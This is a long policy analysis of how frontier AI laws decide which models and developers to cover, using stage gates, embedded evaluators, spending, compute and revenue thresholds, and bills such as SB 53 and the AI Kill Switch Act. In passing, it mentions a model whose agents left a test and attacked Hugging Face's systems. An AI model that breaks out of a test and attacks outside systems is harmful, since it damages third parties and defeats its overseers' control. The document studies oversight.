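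Anthropic made a similar delay at an earlier stage of development. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it postponed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. In the same report, OpenAI complains that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to make its next pause shorter, and a rule that applied to all laboratories would remove that reason.

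### Gates with an outside gatekeeper

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Stage gates suit this aim fairly well because events such as the start of a training run, or the first day that staff use a model, leave records. An auditor can then ask for the review that should have come before the event.

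Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would put an industry standards body in charge of reviewing advanced models up to 30 days before release. He bases the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to create a new expert agency.

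Thirty days is a short time for the review, but not an absurd one. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra's cyber skills to the formal designation, even though it was working with its own model and engineers. The bigger problem is that the review would come late. By then the developer would have finished most of the training, and its staff would probably have used the model for weeks with access to the internet and the company's code. Hassabis's gate would protect the public from a bad release, but it would do nothing about a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

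Hastings-Woodhouse puts the checkpoints much earlier, in a scenario where the US government has brought the development of human-level AI into a single project. The project's staff would need a safety case to pass each formal checkpoint. A board of technical experts would decide whether the project may train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people who manage the risk don't also measure it. The leadership and technical staff could each call an emergency pause.

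Some of this would transfer to private companies, particularly the separate risk team and the staff's right to call a pause. The binding board is harder to transfer, because a regulator that can veto each training run at a private company is in effect running a licensing system, with the delay and lobbying that involves.

### How reactors get their licences

For most of its history, the American safety licensing system for nuclear plants had two stages. A company first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. When the plant was nearly complete, the company applied for an operating licence with the final design and a full safety analysis. The regulator could refuse either, and the company had to show that the plant was safe.

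This system's weakness was the second gate. By the time a company asked to operate its plant, it had spent most of the money, so a late objection was ruinous. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because local authorities would not take part in evacuation planning. Companies disliked the uncertainty, and a regulator who knows that a refusal will waste billions has a strong reason to approve the plant.

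In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added another route, a combined licence that settles the design and the right to operate before construction starts. The licence lists inspections and tests that the plant must pass before the operator loads fuel. Unit 3 at Vogtle in Georgia received its licence in 2012 and permission to load fuel in 2022.

AI developers can't use the combined version yet. It works for reactors because engineers can predict from the design how a reactor will behave, but nobody can describe in advance what a model will do after a long training run. A gate before training can cover computer security, monitoring and the plan for stopping. The decision about whether the model itself is acceptable has to wait for a later gate, after the developer has paid for the training. This is a reason to have several gates during development, so that less is at stake at each one.

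Drug trials are a closer match in one respect, because each phase exposes more people to the product. A first trial in the United States usually involves 20 to 80 people, a second up to several hundred and a third up to several thousand. A company may begin its first human trial 30 days after it files its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, whereas a reactor operator must wait for approval. A similar 30-day rule for AI would prevent a slow regulator from holding developers up, but an understaffed regulator might allow models to proceed without reading the developers' plans.

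### Evaluators who stay

A review at a gate covers only one moment, and a lot can go wrong before the next one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work continuously inside the company, with much the same access as its employees. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system for the United States, with independent examiners modelled on the federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It points out that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made.

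OpenAI's first version, from November, is much more limited than Altman's promise. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, and Transluce, which studies how OpenAI tests its models, will be there for six weeks. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

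Critics mostly object to what the evaluators can't see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who notes that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

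thezvi makes a more damaging point, which is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a company that runs its own gates, this is the check that outsiders need most. An evaluator who had sat in on the review of GPT-6.1 Astra could say how badly it failed and whether GPT-6.2 faced the same tests. METR's study of the largest reinforcement learning run comes nearer to this than the others, but its subject is the model's misbehaviour and not the company's decisions.

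Even with full access, embedded evaluators can't stop a run or a release unless somebody gives them that power. After years inside a company, they may also come to see things its way. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to reduce that risk. American nuclear plants need a licence to operate and also have resident inspectors who monitor them afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise require approval at each stage and use embedded evaluators in between, whose reports it would consider before the next approval.

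### When the steps blur

Real development does not divide neatly into stages. A company may keep training a model after release and update it every week. Under a strict stage rule, each update is either a new model that needs a full review or a continuation that needs none.

American reactor rules let an operator change its plant without prior approval unless the change would, among other things, increase the likelihood of an accident by more than a minimal amount. The operator makes that judgement and keeps a record that inspectors can read. A developer could screen its updates in the same way and send only the substantial ones to a full review. But a developer may have to run most of the review's tests to find out whether an update is minor, whereas an engineer can often calculate what a new valve will do. A simpler rule would require a new review after any large training run or any grant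 of wider permissions, and every few months in case small updates have added up.

Developers can also rename a step. OpenAI's first gate separates research from internal deployment, so a company could avoid it by describing its staff's everyday use as research. It might even do so in good faith. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes counted as research, although few customers will ever use a model on that scale. Defining the step by what changes, rather than by what the company calls it, would solve this. A review could be required before a model can act outside an isolated environment, or before anyone uses it for a purpose other than studying it. Permission records would show when either happened.

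Merging steps is harder to deal with. If a developer mixes reinforcement learning into pre-training and never formally ends the run, there is no start of post-training to attach a gate to. One solution is to put gates inside the run at set increases in compute. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a report each time "effective compute" grows by a certain factor, along with regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and one whenever a listed capability appears. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

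effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

She cites company frameworks that required new evaluations at every 2-fold (OpenAI), 4-fold (Anthropic) and 6-fold (Google DeepMind) increase. For example, the hypothetical model from the first section needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 24 weeks, and we will suppose that the last model to pass a review used 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Review at every | Weeks with a review, same algorithms | Weeks with a review, algorithms twice as efficient |
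| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold increase | 12 and 24 | 6, 12 and 24 |
| 4-fold increase | 24 | 12 |
| 6-fold increase | None | 18 |

The choice of factor matters because a 6-fold rule could let the whole run pass without a review. Multiples also leave long gaps late in the run, because the second half only doubles the total compute. A regulator could instead require reviews at equal intervals of compute. One every 5 × 10^24 FLOP would mean seven during the run, a little over three weeks apart. If the chips stood idle for a week during each review, the run would take 31 weeks instead of 24, and the idle time would cost about $7 million at the 2024 price used earlier. It would be cheaper to test a saved checkpoint while training continues and stop only if the results are bad.

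Although gates of this kind still depend on a number, the developer can estimate from its own plan when the run will reach it, so both sides can prepare for the review as they would for any other scheduled step.

A stage rule with no size filter would cover every student who trains a small model for a course. Public websites host well over a million models, and if each needed only two weeks of one reviewer's time, reviewing them all would take about 40,000 years of work. Lighter duties would help, such as a short form for most models and a full review for a few, but someone would still have to decide which models get the full review. Hastings-Woodhouse can mostly leave this question aside because in her scenario the government runs the only project. In a market with thousands of developers, lawmakers have to choose a filter, and a filter for review before training has to work before there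 is a model to test.

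## Developer-based and combined triggers

Company size is one filter that works before there is a model to test. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) would make it the main trigger. Ball had argued against compute thresholds a year earlier, and he and Ramakrishnan think capability thresholds share some of the same faults. Both kinds of threshold measure a model, while much of the risk comes from the company that builds and runs it.

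### Why regulate the company

A model's traits soon become an outdated guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers could try to count reasoning time as well, but a later technique may fall outside that definition too.

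Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case that is hard to handle by counting compute, in which a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then trains a new model on that design with far less compute. The new model might deserve the same oversight because a covered model made it possible. But lawmakers would then have to decide whether the same reasoning applies if human researchers did half the work, or if the new model designs another.

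Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous release. It might also have a capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Tests of either one alone might find little risk, but someone with access to both could combine them.

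The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending allows the law to cover a new company before its first expensive training run. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a law could count only spending on compute.

Unlike a capability threshold, this trigger gives a company no reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability, because the company's duties are the same whatever its tests show. It also doesn't require anyone to define a "new model". The developer would report on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, both at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision, whether it calls that a release or an update. For a company that changes its model every week, this is much simpler than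 working out which changes need a review.

American law already treats banks and insurers in roughly this way, with duties that depend partly on their size. Medicines are different, because the regulator reviews each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk can change. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer usually can't make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service that the developer runs on its own servers and keeps changing is more like the bank's product. The comparison is weaker for published weights, which the developer can't control once people have downloaded them.

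### Small firms and harmless projects

The most obvious problem with a spending threshold is that it can miss a small company with an efficient model. At the 2024 price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip time. A company could do one every month for $840 million a year and stay below the threshold. Salaries and failed experiments would use up much of the remaining room under the threshold, but a company needs only one such run to have a very capable model, and distilling somebody else's model costs far less.

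Ball's own objection to compute thresholds also applies here, because research spending is another expense that companies want to cut and that better algorithms reduce.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they think their trigger will no longer be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. A separate rule might work if the smaller companies were few enough to list. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without agreement between countries. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. They still want a rule for the largest developers, because they expect new kinds of danger to appear there first.

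That is also the best argument for compute thresholds, and neither trigger tracks a capability as it spreads to cheap models. A developer-based trigger is better for duties about security, staff and internal decisions, because these belong to a company, but it has no clear advantage in finding dangerous models.

The opposite complaint is that the trigger covers a large firm's harmless work. A company that spends $2 billion on general-purpose AI may also build a spam filter. This hardly matters if the duty is a regular report to a regulator, because the report can cover the spam filter in one line. It would matter more under the heaviest duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, such as constant inspections like those at nuclear plants, because a company could face them for spending $1 billion on models that nobody considers dangerous.

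Companies might also divide their research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for example through banking rules that treat companies under common control as one. With so few frontier developers, such a scheme would be easy to notice.

### California's mixture

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a halfway version as a sensible first step. The law would apply to a developer once it had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's duties would then cover its whole business. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), enacted less than three months after their paper, is similar but adds several conditions.

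**Compute.** The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The hypothetical model from the first section, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below the threshold. If its developer then used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model. A developer counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so it can't wait until the end of the run to comply.

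The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". So a small firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with little compute does not seem to qualify, no matter how dangerous the resulting model is.

**Revenue.** The heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could be large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grows from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028. A laboratory funded by investors rather than sales never reaches the threshold.

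**Stages and dates.** The table shows when each duty applies.

| When | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At all times | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly |
| On releasing a new or substantially modified model | Publish basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
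| Every three months | Nothing | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Nothing further |

The release report informs the public, but it may appear at the same time as the model, so this stage-based trigger doesn't give officials a chance to object before release. The statute also defines "deploy" narrowly. The term covers making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer's own staff don't count as a third party.

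The quarterly summaries are supposed to cover what happens before release. A developer that lets its staff use a new model from 2 January might not have to send anything until the end of March. It can also set a different reasonable schedule if it informs the state's Office of Emergency Services. The safety framework must describe how the developer reviews risk before using a model "extensively" internally, but the statute doesn't define that term.

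The framework must also include the capability thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. California lets the developer choose these thresholds but requires it to follow its own framework. The state set the compute and revenue thresholds itself, presumably because those were easier to write into a statute.

From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended changes to these definitions every year. The Legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. California acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require additional legislation. Until then, officials cannot extend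 the law to a dangerous small model, whereas the European Commission can add one under its own rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the time for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These changes make the duties stricter for companies the laws already cover, but don't extend them to small firms with dangerous models.

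### Anthropic's federal proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law. It would cover a company that develops models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the European Union uses, if the company also has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The "or" in the money test improves on California's version because it covers a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The only revenue that counts is from AI, so the supermarket chain's grocery sales no longer matter.

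The lower compute threshold makes less difference than it seems to. At the 2024 price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, or 0.7 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. Nearly every company that builds general-purpose models on that budget will have passed the compute threshold, and the spending test excludes companies that passed it on smaller budgets. In effect, Anthropic's proposal is a developer-based trigger with a compute condition that mostly excludes companies that spend a lot on AI without training large models.

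Some of the duties depend on stages. A developer would publish a system card when it publicly releases a model that is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than any it has released before. It would also publish one when it releases a similar model with materially weaker safeguards, which is useful because removing a safeguard can create a danger without adding compute or capability. The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and include any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than its public ones.

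Anthropic thinks the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities, but it doesn't propose a level or a date. A government agency would review the coverage rules at least once a year, which would provide a regular opportunity to make the change. The first law would still not cover a start-up that built a dangerous model with little compute.

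Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further than California by asking that government have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose these risks. A company has far more reason to contest a trigger that can lead to a ban on its main product than one that can lead only to a report.

### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's duties applied to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that licensed outside organisations would audit those developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

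In July the two sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its compute threshold is meant to be 10^26 operations, though the printed text reads "10✖26". As in California, compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold.

The bill then divides developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

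| Size of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each release, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, including of internal use |

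Using three years of accounts makes it less likely that one unusual year will move a company in or out of a group. Requiring both revenue and spending is worse than Anthropic's version, because a laboratory without products stays in the lightest group however much it spends. Spending on security and evaluation also counts towards the total, so a developer just below a threshold could cross it by doing more safety work. This spending is an odd thing to count, though at this scale it will rarely change which group a developer is in.

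The FRONTIER Act's more serious fault is that it lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials must consider progress in algorithms when they set the thresholds, although such progress is partly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If cheaper models had a dangerous capability, officials could respond only by asking Congress for a new law.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices, and if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

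A threshold set in dollars rises in FLOP as chips get cheaper, without a vote to change it. At the 2024 price, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The revenue test could also exempt the newest models, if each one counts as a separate system. A model released in January 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so it could not make its operator qualify until January 2028. By then the operator may have released a successor with the same exemption. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and an early update would be a good place to fix this problem.

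Another bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, uses compute alone. It covers every model above 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to approve any new definition.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. They had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so its triggers may change too. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass his summer AI legislation before the new Congress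 opens on 3 January. Democrats will then control both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of their work on AI as unclear.

Three hypothetical developers show how much the wording matters. A research laboratory has no products, spends $3 billion a year, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that only its staff use. A software company earns $20 billion a year, spends $2 billion of it on general-purpose AI, and has never trained a model with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up with $10 million in revenue has distilled a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP that is extremely good at hacking.

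| Rule | Research laboratory | Software company | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

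All five miss the start-up, which only a capability threshold would catch. The laboratory's treatment is harder to defend. Its model is the most powerful of the three, and a thief could steal it or staff could lose control of it whether or not the laboratory sells anything. Lawmakers used a revenue test to protect small businesses, but a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year is not a small business.

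### Who, when and how strictly

The similarities among these laws and proposals suggest a general design in which the developer's size determines who is covered, stages determine when reviews happen, and capabilities determine how strict the requirements are.

Suppose a company expects to spend $1.5 billion on AI next year. In January, before training anything, it registers with the regulator and describes its security. It files a safety plan before its first large training run. Before staff can use the finished model for everyday work, the company tests it for dangerous skills and sends the regulator the results. If the model is poor at hacking and biology, a short report is enough. If it reaches something like OpenAI's Critical level, outside evaluators examine the safeguards, and only approved users get the riskiest abilities when the model is released. Later updates go through the same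 tests if they involve a lot of training or give the model wider permissions.

This arrangement uses each measure for something it does reasonably well. A company can forecast its own spending a year ahead, a stage provides a date, and capability is the closest of the three to the danger. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, officials have to assess a model's skills before anyone knows whether it is a covered model.

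A combined rule is more work for both developers and regulators, though. The developer needs accountants to classify its spending, engineers to count its compute, and records of who used which model and when, before it starts on the capability tests. The regulator needs people who understand each of these well enough to challenge the developer's answers. A large developer can pay for this more easily than a public agency.

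A combined trigger also gives a company more to dispute. The company might claim that $600 million of its research budget was product development, that a reinforcement learning run was a failed experiment, or that its staff's use of a model was not yet extensive. If the law applies only when every condition holds, the company needs to win only one of these arguments.

The same structure makes gaps more likely. Suppose a law has three conditions, each of which picks out 90 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, then

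| The law covers a model if it meets | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all three conditions | 73% (0.9³) | 0.1% (0.1³) |
| any one condition | 99.9% (1 − 0.1³) | 27% (1 − 0.9³) |

In practice, errors overlap because rich companies tend to train large models, so the two kinds of law would differ less. A law that requires all of its conditions to be met will still miss more danger than any one of those conditions would alone.

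The AI Kill Switch Act lets the department give an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing, and only for systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and that OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not have applied, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The department might reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's systems, but it would still have to show that the unreleased model was a covered system, and it would have to argue all this during an emergency.

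Lawmakers can close some gaps by joining conditions with "or", as Anthropic does with revenue and spending. They can also let officials check a later condition when an earlier one isn't met, for instance by letting a regulator test a small company's model after a credible warning. The least burdensome change would be to require every developer of general-purpose models to report incidents. Under SB 53, California encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it, and developers with no frontier model have no duty to report at all. With the broader duty, the start-up in the table would have nothing to file until something went wrong, and the regulator would then learn about its model even though it fell below every size threshold.

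## Where in development capabilities arise

Regulators could rely on a single trigger if nearly all of a model's ability came from one compute-intensive step. Pre-training came close to being that step until about September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before then used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Developers have since found large gains in reinforcement learning, in training on the outputs of stronger models, in the software around a model and in letting it work longer on each answer. Some of these methods now use as much compute as pre-training and others use almost none, so a trigger that counts compute could miss the gains from the latter.

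### Pre-training

Pre-training improves a model at many things at once, because its data covers so many subjects. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten. If GPT-5 had kept to the pattern of the earlier generations, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

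Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model.

In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the techniques behind "reasoning models" such as o1, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance from only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost closer to $500 million.

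For GPT-5, OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the spare compute for experiments and the training data, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that pre-training has stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, estimated the usual return on pre-training from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of one another, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra compute predicted.

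Epoch AI's comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was using more compute for development overall but less for the final training run. The European rule leaves out failed experiments, so GPT-5's official total would include little of that increase, whereas a trigger based on research spending would count all of it.

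### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes to generating attempts at tasks, and chips are less efficient at generating text than at processing it in bulk. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35 per cent of full speed in pre-training and 5–20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours as pre-training for the same number of FLOP, so a FLOP count understates the chip time it requires.

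Until recently, the reasoning phase of training used relatively little compute. In 2025, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that this phase typically used 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, when xAI had already trained Grok 3 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI warned that nobody had settled what to count as part of this phase, because some developers get much of the same gain from ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples.

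*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used for the base model's entire pre-training. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85 per cent of the compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent is the original training of Kimi K2.5, the open model it is built on, Cursor would have added about 5.7 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's original training used. That would be 17 times the threshold at which a company becomes the provider of a modified model under the European one-third rule.

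The 85 per cent includes further pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. These are also a company's own figures for a specialised model, so they are weak evidence about the split at OpenAI or Google.

Post-training's higher share of compute changes what a compute threshold can detect. When post-training used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, a developer could triple it and add only 2 per cent to the total. If a model uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, tripling the reinforcement learning adds 50 per cent. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could scale post-training tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. Growth at that rate can't last much longer, because each further increase multiplies the cost of the whole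 model.

Ord, at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's benchmark data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to argue that the returns from scaling reinforcement learning are already poor. He estimated that a developer needs 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. The early gains took little extra compute because developers had started from so little. Epoch AI replied that the estimate was based on little data and that the methods had probably become more efficient since. It also pointed out that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference.

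Capability thresholds are affected by whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, testers could find a dangerous skill in the base model by giving it many attempts. If it creates new skills, finding no dangerous skill in the base model is much weaker evidence that the trained model has none.

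Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of candidate lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

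On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had almost never appeared before, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. The larger models got better at solving a puzzle on the first try, but their chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries barely rose and sometimes fell. For most puzzles, a tester who gave the model repeated tries would have found the skill before reinforcement learning began. The exceptions were among the hardest puzzles, so testing at that stage might miss a skill that no earlier model has had.

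Shen and colleagues also found that a better pre-trained model improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended up stronger after the same amount of it. When the compute budget was small, using nearly all of it for pre-training worked best. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew.

These models are very small. The largest pre-training run in the main sweep used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute in a frontier run. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pre-training, which is slight evidence that the finding generalizes. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, predicts that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget and then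 falls. Lawmakers can't assume that the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning will settle at a particular value.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation takes much less compute than training by trial and error, because the student model is trained on answers the teacher model can already produce, often with the reasoning that led to them.

The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP for its reasoning phase, a thousandth or less of the usual amount at the time. At the 2024 price from the section on compute thresholds, that is about $70 of chip time, or perhaps a few hundred dollars at realistic efficiency. These figures exclude the base model's pre-training and the compute used to generate the training examples with other models. Including both makes the total cost of the skill high, though others had already paid most of it.

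In distillation, the teacher can be the same model as the student instead of a bigger one. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the model this way. When the model made a local mistake, the training software inserted a hint. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. The model with the hint then served as teacher to the same model without it. A rule that treats distillation as a transfer between two separate models would be hard to apply to this kind of training.

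A system can improve greatly by teaching itself over many rounds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained the program's network to pick, without searching, the moves that the search had found. The improved network guided a better search in the next round.

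After 40 days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Each round of training built some of the gain from search into the weights, so using that gain no longer took extra computation at inference.

Ord thinks developers might do the same with language models, but he isn't at all sure it would work. The process could stall after a few rounds, or work for mathematics and code but not for fields where answers can't be checked automatically. If it did work, a model could improve greatly through many small rounds of training, without one large run to attract attention. A running total of compute would still count these rounds if it included the compute used to generate the model's own private training data, as the European total does.

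### The software around the model

Scaffolding can change a model's test result a great deal without any further training. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day of the model's launch. These are some of the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

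| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
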